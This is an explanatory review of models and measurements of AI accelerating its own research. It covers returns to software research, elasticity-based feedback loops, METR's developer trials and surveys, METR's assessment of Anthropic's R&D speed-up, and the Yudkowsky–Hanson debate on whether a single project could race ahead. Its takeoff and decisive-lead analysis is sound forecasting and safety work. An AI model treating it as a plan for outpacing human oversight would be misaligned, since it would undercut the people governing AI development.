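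The range is much wider once a model includes the "generation time", the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. A singularity then requires A to grow without limit and the generation times to add up to a finite total. The outcome depends mostly on the second requirement. If generation n takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if generation n adds only 1/n to A. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

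He concludes that no measurement of current returns can confirm or rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on how f(A) behaves as A keeps growing. He still counts high current returns as limited evidence for one. Whether a singularity occurs may matter little for safety in practice, because takeoff could be rapid without one. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

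Some measures can also become infinite after only a small underlying change. A machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, and Ord thinks METR's time horizon is similar. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Lifland had argued that the horizon trend must bend upwards for AI to ever beat people at tasks of every length. Ord's point doesn't refute that argument, but it does mean that an infinite horizon would be weaker evidence of general ability than it seems.

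### More copies or better ones

Ord notes that if A measures how efficiently AI runs, the standard model describes a growing number of AI researchers who never get smarter. He calls this a "labour explosion". Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, compare this with the case in which AI does get smarter.

If all software progress reduces the compute needed to run AI, the condition for acceleration is the familiar r > 1. If it all reduces the compute needed to train AI instead, a laboratory with fixed chips can train a more capable AI but can't run more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, and get the same condition.

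They call this assumption "potentially questionable". To see what depends on it, let one doubling of training efficiency be worth θ doublings of the workforce. Research labour is then proportional to A^θ, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(θλ − β)

so the condition becomes r > 1/θ. If θ is 0.5, r has to exceed 2. If θ is 2, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, an r of just over 0.5 is enough. Chan and colleagues suspect that θ may be above 1, since even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Radford's irreplaceability, which counts against the standard model, would then make an explosion more likely. Existing estimates of r for AI need this correction, because they use training efficiency.

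Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast an explosion might be. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

Most models use a λ below 1. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, reaching ten times the speed would take about three years. But the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any initial jump from a larger workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than current systems.

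### A loop as a product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a network of arrows, each with its own elasticity, and find the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. In their main loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. With chips and human researchers fixed, progress accelerates if

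r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The formula works at any stage of automation, because the middle term can be small today and larger later. It also avoids the problem of scale that Chalmers encountered in 2010. If a different scale makes every gain in capability look twice as large, the last term doubles and the middle one halves, so the product doesn't change.

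The model measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so the model sets r to 1. In past AI models, 1% more training compute added about 0.065 index points, and the model assumes that 1% more software efficiency does the same. The loop therefore has a strength of 1 if each additional index point raises research effort by about 15%.

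They compare this threshold with the record of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

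Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of four is very likely too high, and engineering is only one part of research. The true average may therefore be well below 9%. But the latest models may have had a larger effect than the average. If the first eight points had made no difference, the last eight would have added 19% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

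The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r, which in turn depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing. The table varies that growth rate and keeps the paper's other inputs the same.

| Growth of software efficiency per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

All three rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The lowest covers only the main training stage at frontier scale, and the highest covers every kind of software improvement. At the highest rate, 9% would be enough.

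### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

The feedback loop only requires AI that is good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which feeds back into AI research, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Their condition for acceleration includes only narrow capability.

Broad capability would accelerate too if each improvement in algorithms kept adding about as much to it as before. That might not happen if, for instance, broad capability depends on data that people can collect only slowly. The authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software, games and mathematics and slow progress in messier fields. They also describe how a narrow acceleration could lead to a broad one. While improving its benchmark scores, a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns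 from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

Acceleration may also be temporary, because AI will probably help with some parts of its own development more than others. For example, if training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one nine times as efficient but cannot improve the other, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. The improved part now uses only a tenth of the remaining compute, so even reducing its compute to zero would make training just 11% more efficient. A feedback loop that was strong enough to accelerate progress at first would therefore stall, even if AI remained as good at improving that part as before.

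Low ceilings have the same effect. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new architectures. Their "growth spurts" illustrate Ord's warning about local measurements, since a laboratory could correctly measure a loop strength above 1 a few months before the spurt ended.

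### The loop through the wider economy

More capable AI also earns money, which pays for more chips and more research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two hardware loops are more likely to sustain acceleration, but they are slower because factories take years to build.

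*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop would.

Software and hardware progress can accelerate together even if neither could accelerate alone. Suppose that 1% better software raises the speed of software progress by 0.8% and of hardware progress by 0.3%, while 1% better hardware raises the speed of hardware progress by 0.7% and of software progress by 0.3%. Neither field could accelerate by itself, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. Together they accelerate, because the combined strength of the feedback is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.3)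 and (0.3, 0.7), which is about 1.05 and therefore above 1.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation don't prevent the singularity if automation advances quickly enough. Ord's argument about generation times is especially relevant here, because building a chip factory will always take some time. The six-year result is more useful as evidence that growth would speed up a great deal than as a forecast of when it would peak.

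Cunningham and colleagues have not yet calibrated the economic loops, but their figures allow a very rough estimate. At 9% per index point, the software loop has a strength of just under 0.6. If spending on training compute rises in proportion to revenue, one more index point would have to raise revenue by 6–7% to supply the other 0.4 needed to reach the threshold. Over 16 points, revenue would have to grow a little less than threefold. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, so the combined loop could already be close to the threshold. But some of that revenue comes from customers who are only now adopting existing models, and investors still pay for most of the companies' spending.

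### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli returns to software alone and splits A into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work a chip does on those tasks. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency, so quality and quantity are still interchangeable within a single task. That assumption is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

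The model combines tasks in the same way as Aghion and his co-authors did, with chips in place of other machines and σ below 1. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour in human equivalents, and f the share of tasks AI can do. Research effort R then has two upper limits:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L · (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

These are the total supply of labour and the limit set by human tasks in Aghion's model. The table uses that model with σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, and gives research effort as a multiple of what people could do without AI.

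| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 960 | 130,000 |

More AI labour hardly helps while people still do half the tasks. A laboratory with only ten times as much AI labour as human labour gains nothing from automating the last 10% of tasks, because its fixed supply of chips has to be spread over more tasks.

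To get the conditions for an explosion, let AI labour grow in proportion to A^η and the human share of tasks, 1 − f, shrink in proportion to A^(−μ). The limits then grow as A^η and A^(μ/(1−σ)), and in the long run research effort follows whichever grows more slowly. The research equation says that the growth rate of A is R^λ · A^(−β), so it keeps rising only if

λη/β > 1  and  λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Tadepalli calls the left-hand sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns. If capability returns are too low, the remaining human tasks hold research back, as in Baumol's cost disease. If efficiency returns are too low, AI can do almost everything, but the number of AI researchers grows too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. An explosion can happen in this model even though people always keep some of the tasks, because their share keeps shrinking.

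These conditions apply to the very long run. In the middle column of the table, where there is 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, research effort rises about 36-fold as AI goes from doing half the tasks to 90% of them, without any improvement in efficiency. A laboratory could therefore accelerate sharply for a while before slowing down, even if the efficiency condition fails.

### Estimating the two returns

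Like r, both returns are ratios of growth rates if past growth was steady:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research labour

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1−σ) × growth of research labour)

Tadepalli measures research labour by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and efficiency by the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance. The best direct estimate of this cost comes from falling prices of open models over only about a year and a half, so Tadepalli averages it with three estimates from training.

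| What the estimate measures | Growth per year | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average gives efficiency returns of 1.07, or 1.26 without the last row. That row is hard to dismiss because the larger gains relied on growth in compute, which a software intelligence explosion would not have. However, the row concerns training, while the model uses the cost of running AI. The choice of denominator matters as much, since the efficiency returns fall to 0.80 if research inputs also include experiment compute, which has grown faster.

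Estimating capability returns takes more steps. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. Combining these figures with a σ of 0.61 gives capability returns of 3.45.

The 60% share depends on only 15 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than an hour lowers the share to about 30% and lowers the estimate of capability returns to about 1.4. The longest measured task took 18.5 hours, so the model also depends on the assumption that projects lasting months follow the same pattern.

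Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges and on data too noisy to support a precise figure. The central estimate is so close to the threshold that almost any balanced range around it will put about half the draws on each side.

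The more useful result is that efficiency progress is the input most worth measuring. Learning its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

Tadepalli also suggests that a government could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency progress. At the central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by 6% would be enough. At the top of the 95% interval, 2.52, they would have to fall by 60%, so a regulator would need much better data before choosing a limit.

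### Why similar data give different answers

The three calibrations share many sources and have fairly similar values of r. They differ mainly in the assumed response of research effort to better software. In the table, a response of 1 means that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort.

| Calibration | Returns to research | Response of research effort | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
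| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Chan and colleagues get a response of 1 by assuming that AI does all the research. In Tadepalli's model, the response approaches 1 in the long run, as long as capability stays ahead of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the response from what engineers report while people still do much of the work. They find that the loop is currently too weak for an explosion, but this doesn't rule one out later, when AI may do more of the work. Chan and colleagues accept this finding and expect the gains from newer systems to be approaching the threshold.

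The two optimistic rows also leave out experiment compute. A shortage of it could keep the response below 1 no matter how many tasks AI could do. Engineers' reports already include some of this effect, since engineers also have to wait for their experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how fast their algorithms are improving. They would also like randomised trials to measure how much more research people complete with a more capable model. If the response is rising from 0.56 towards 1, each new model should add more to research effort than the one before.

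## Measured speed-up of research inside AI laboratories, 2025–2026

Cunningham and colleagues used a survey of Anthropic's staff, who said that AI made them four times as productive, to estimate how strongly research responds to better AI. Randomised experiments with programmers a few months earlier had found average gains of about 20% at most. Models improved in between, but the survey and the experiments also measure different things, and neither measures the speed of research as a whole.

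### Experiments with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. Forecasters quote the result as a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, because developers who need 4% to 18% less time work 1/0.96 to 1/0.82 times as fast.

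METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than measured, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were dropping out of the study. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and more developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided problems that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Timing also became unreliable, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

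*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% with assumptions chosen to favour large gains, which is still far below fourfold. But the trial involved open-source developers in late 2025, and laboratory staff in 2026 had better models, some of them unreleased.

### Speed and value

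Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth with it (value). The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question's wording.

A made-up example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week working as before and the other 10 using AI to build interactive charts that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 130 hours, so the speed-up is 3.25 times. But nobody would have spent 100 hours on those charts without AI. If the charts are worth no more to the project than 10 hours of ordinary work, AI hasn't increased the value of the week.

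METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys are thinking of speed. The samples have also been small, with fewer than 20 people for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and 130 in a Slack poll for Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk.

According to the AI Futures Project, the reported gain at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. This growth rate is very rough, because the first figure is a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

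Respondents to METR's survey may also have exaggerated. Seven of them claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how inaccurate the developers' estimates had been in 2025.

### From coding to research

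Laboratories' own figures are mostly about code. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who found that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI similarly stated that the share of its research compute going to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Both figures show that AI writes a lot of code, but an eightfold rise in code need not mean that useful work rose as much.

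Even a true speed-up in coding shrinks on its way to research. If coding is a share s of the work and becomes k times as fast while the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With s = 0.5 and k = 4, this is 1/(0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6. With infinitely fast coding, it would be 2. Research labour is only one input to software progress, and software progress is only one source of more capable AI. The table calculates the rest of the example, assuming labour and experiment compute have equal weight with σ = 1, and software normally supplies half of the growth in effective compute.

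| Stage | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Coding | 4 |
| Research labour | 1.6 |
| Software progress | 1.26 |
| Overall AI progress | 1.13 |

A laboratory whose engineers truthfully report a fourfold gain in coding might therefore be improving its models only 13% faster.

According to the AI Futures Project, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, privately estimated the speed-up of AI research labour at 1.7, which is close to the figure in the second row. Greenblatt explained the gap between coding and research in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). AI is best at work it can easily check by itself, because it can keep testing and fixing until the result is right. Some research tasks are like this, such as writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification. Most research needs either expensive test runs or good judgment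 about what to try.

Greenblatt tested the same set-up of AI agents on two large software projects and an AI research task. On the software projects, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On the research task, they did between a few days' and a little over a week's worth, mostly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. The research task was hard because the agents had to improve something that people had already optimised well.

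There is some evidence that AI's judgment is improving. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

The assumption that coding is half the work is also crude, and replacing it requires a list of what AI researchers do. Epoch AI has published a list of over sixty tasks in six categories, modelled on O*NET, the American database of occupations and their tasks. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it, and it calls the list a first attempt and invites corrections. Estimating a speed-up from such ratings requires knowing how much time each task takes and whether people can move to the tasks that AI has not automated.

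### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Researchers using surveys and time sheets try to estimate AI's overall effect on research from its parts. In the autumn of 2026, METR instead asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and then how much of the change was due to AI. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

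Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's judgment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing.

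The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

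METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. This matches the acceleration that the AI Futures Project inferred for its November forecast. (Greenblatt's 1.7 was for labour alone, so it implied a much smaller effect on progress.)

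Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The measurement favors tasks with clear answers, where AI is most useful, so it may have captured the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues expected to come first.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar, though its public wording gave a different impression. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

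The exact size of the speed-up matters because a doubling plausibly due to AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

A doubling would also be faster than most forecasters had expected. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

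### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, worked backwards from its result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra points out that if overall progress doubles while training compute stays on its old trend, software progress must more than double. If software used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, it must now supply three times as much as before, or 2.5 times as much if it used to supply two thirds. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about AI's share of the acceleration.

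If labour and compute have equal weights and σ = 1, making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires research labour to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised this to perhaps 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 times.

The answer depends on how well labour can replace experiment compute. The table shows the same calculation for lower values of σ, without adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find.

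| σ | Labour speed-up for 2× software progress | For 2.5× | For 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 0.67 | 5.8 | 14 | 42 |
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic's experiment compute stayed on trend, σ can't be much below 0.6, and Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate must be wrong. This bound is probably the report's most useful contribution to the models. It is less informative about an explosion, in which labour would increase a thousandfold or more.

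The result is also hard to reconcile with the view that AI is mainly a coding tool. By the formula in the coding example, a fourfold gain in labour is possible only if at most 25% of the original work still runs at its old speed, and a ninefold gain only if at most 11% does. Either AI was already speeding up most of Anthropic researchers' work by October 2026, or benchmark progress overstates overall progress. The staff's figure of 12 supports the first explanation, but self-reports have been too high before.

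### What the measurements can tell a model

Uplift data bear most directly on the share of research tasks that AI can do and on how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. For the second, the gain from a slightly better model is more relevant than the total gain from using AI, because self-sustaining acceleration requires roughly 15% more research effort per index point. METR's trials compared working with AI to working without it, so they can't measure the gain from a slightly better model.

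The data reveal little about how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But AI's help with research was growing over the same months, and the added labor can hide an increase in the difficulty of finding ideas. The measurements from 2026 also can't show how far software is from its ceiling.

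Researchers have asked laboratories for data that would separate these effects. Besides the spending and efficiency figures already mentioned, Cunningham and colleagues want:

- the training compute of models released since 2024
- staff numbers that distinguish researchers from engineers and junior from senior people
- efficiency gains measured at several scales of training
- the share of technical advances that AI produced
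- results from AI working alone on real training problems

METR's requests take less effort to meet. It recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, survey enough people, and direct the questions to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools.

Companies have a reason to refuse the more detailed requests. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and a breakdown of which algorithms improved, by how much and with how much compute would probably qualify. METR partly addressed this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

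## Which of the 2008 disagreements became parameters

METR's report on Anthropic gave modellers better values for some of their inputs. Several parts of the 2008 debate never became inputs, however, and better values can settle only the parts that did.

| Disagreement in 2008 | What represents it in later models |
|---|---|
| How large are the returns to self-improvement? | r, the returns to software research |
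| Does progress need many inputs at once? | σ, how easily one input replaces another |
| Does hardware or do ideas set the pace? | separate growth rates for compute and software efficiency |
| Does one project pull ahead, or does everyone advance together? | usually nothing |
| Do a few large insights matter most, or many small ones? | usually nothing |
| Which past cases count as evidence? | the choice of dataset |

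### Returns, inputs and hardware

Yudkowsky's k and the later r measure nearly the same thing, and both have a threshold of 1. Anyone who estimates r has to say what counts as an improvement and as effort, which nobody had to do in 2008, and this makes it possible to see why the estimates differ. Published values for AI fall on both sides of 1, largely because researchers account differently for smarter AI and for scarce experiments.

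But r captures only part of Yudkowsky's argument. He expected an AI to rewrite the process that designs it. Human engineers have never been able to do this to themselves, and the historical data on r come from their work. If an AI changed how it does research, r might change too, and we couldn't use past data to estimate by how much.

Hanson's claim that useful tools need thousands of contributions from a large community lost more when it became the parameter σ. Most models keep only a few inputs, such as labour, experiment compute and the separate tasks within research. They leave out what Hanson called "content", the knowledge people have accumulated in books, habits and institutions. In the 2011 follow-up debate, he argued that humans with better-designed brains would still lose to the rest of us if they had to start from nothing in a forest.

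*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 attempt to score the debate's predictions, treats how much AI depends on human-produced data as an open question. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but language models learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for its data section, more than it lists for architecture.

The dispute over hardware and ideas is the closest to being settled. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer from that year, or maybe even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Yet between 2012 and 2020 the compute used for machine-learning runs doubled about every six months, and most of the gains in performance depended on it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* therefore sides with Hanson on this question, since he had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough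 to use old methods more vigorously.

Later measurements are more favorable to Yudkowsky. At the rates measured since Cotra's report, software accounts for 46% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, although some software gains depended on having more compute. Yudkowsky's guess about desktops also remains in the debate as a claim about how far software is from its ceiling, a distance Davidson and Houlden estimate at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

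### The missing lead

Whether a single project could outrun the world was arguably the main subject of the 2008 debate. Most takeoff models can't address it. Davidson's model follows the largest training run in the world, the AI Futures Model follows a leading company, and the economists' models mostly follow an aggregate. A modeller who wanted to include rivals could start with a simple formula:

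leader's advantage = 2^(time rivals need to copy an advance ÷ time software takes to double)

The table uses two doubling times from Davidson and Houlden's simulation, three months before AI takes over the research and 11 days just afterwards.

| Rivals' delay | Software doubles every 3 months | Software doubles every 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 7 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 100,000 times |

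A six-month lead that hardly matters today could therefore become decisive, even if no one gets better at keeping secrets. But if AI also made copying faster, the lead might stay small. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about both numbers in the formula, and modellers have focused on the doubling time.

There is some evidence on how easily AIs can copy what other AIs have learned, and Hanson clearly did better than Yudkowsky on this point. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. If two of them separately formed a concept of an apple, he wrote, their further thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they usually do when a technology matures, and thought this would make sharing easier. Most leading systems now use transformers, and an improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text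 alike. People can even combine two fine-tuned versions of an image generator by averaging their weights.

These examples mostly come from a period when laboratories published many of their methods. Anthropic's redactions in METR's 2026 report suggest that companies now value secrecy. Even an advance that is easy to transfer in principle can stay inside one company for months.

### Large insights and smooth curves

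In the research equation, A rises smoothly as research effort accumulates. A thousand small improvements are represented the same way as one discovery with the same total effect, as long as the average pace is equal. This is reasonable for a long-run average, but Yudkowsky's fast takeoff depended partly on individual discoveries. He thought that about ten insights might separate the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and that only one or two of them might be important.

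Hanson didn't deny that large insights exist. He guessed that their sizes follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. That guess would be easy to turn into a parameter. In a common version of the power law, called a Pareto distribution, the largest 1% of insights supply a share of all progress equal to

0.01^(1 − 1/a)

where a larger exponent a means fewer extreme cases. If a is 2, the top 1% supply a tenth of the progress. If a is 1.1, they supply about two thirds. Hanson and Yudkowsky could both have accepted the formula and argued about a.

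*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* leans towards Hanson here as well, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues later traced most of the efficiency gain they could explain to just two changes, which favours Yudkowsky. Their figures are uncertain, but they are based on measurements, while Altman's remark is one executive's description of one model. The question therefore looks more open than it did in 2023.

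Models of AI progress sometimes allow for jumps, but mostly as a complication. Erdil and colleagues allowed for sudden gains in their chess data so that the jumps wouldn't distort their estimate of r, and Davidson assigned a small probability to a large jump outside his model. Neither tried to forecast how often a discovery large enough to change the outcome would occur.

### From farming to chess logs

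The disagreement over which history to use has narrowed. In 2008, Hanson argued from farming and industry, and Yudkowsky from chimpanzees and the evolution of the brain, but nobody proposed a test of which was the better guide. The debate now draws on records of chess programs, image classifiers and language models. The choice of dataset still determines the answer, since the same paper puts r below 1 for chess and above 1 for computer vision. But people who prefer different datasets can at least agree on what would make one of them better, such as a longer record or a closer resemblance to AI research.

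Hanson largely won the argument about which analytical tools to use. He wanted to use concepts that economists had already tested, and most later models are built on economists' equation for research. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds that his approach worked well, because economic theory correctly predicted convergence and sharing, while Yudkowsky's inferences from skulls and evolution misled him about compute. Oddly, Hanson's tools now often produce something closer to Yudkowsky's conclusion, because ordinary growth equations allow years of progress within months when AI researchers replace human ones.

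### What Hanson and Yudkowsky say now

Hanson restated his view in *AI Risk Again* in March 2023, when ChatGPT had alarmed many people. He still extrapolates from earlier jumps in growth but is more cautious about the numbers. He now expects the next jump sometime in the next few centuries. He expects the transition to take roughly a decade, up from his earlier estimate of a few years at most. He puts the doubling time afterwards at a few months or less, compared with a week to a month before. His reasons include the doubling time of a fully automated factory, which he estimates at a few months. He also notes that gains from algorithms have been close to gains from hardware.

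Hanson considers foom logically possible but "crazy far" from past experience. He thinks it would require a small venture to find one extremely potent innovation and keep it from everyone else while its power grew explosively. The resulting system would have to be good at nearly everything, coordinate its own enormous internal organisation, and act on its own plans instead of serving as a tool. Hanson grants that humans, farming and industry each probably began with a single underlying innovation, but he notes that these were the three biggest innovations in history and that large parts of the world grew together in each case. He thinks a language model that predicts text as well as a person could not foom unless it was also very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI.

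Hanson published the post two months after Davidson's draft report, but he doesn't mention Davidson's model or any other quantitative model of takeoff. His estimate of a decade is close to Davidson's guess for how long the economy would take to put AI to use, though Davidson based his on compute and adoption and Hanson used the history of growth. They could agree about the economy and still disagree about what happens inside a laboratory, which Hanson's method doesn't cover.

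In *What are reasonable AI fears*, also from 2023, Hanson argued that three kinds of advance are each rare: very sudden ones, ones that improve many abilities at once, and powerful ones that a single project keeps secret for long. A reader objected that the first two are correlated, because an AI able to improve itself would probably also advance suddenly. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of all three occurring together is 1 in 8,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 400 if a broad advance is always sudden.

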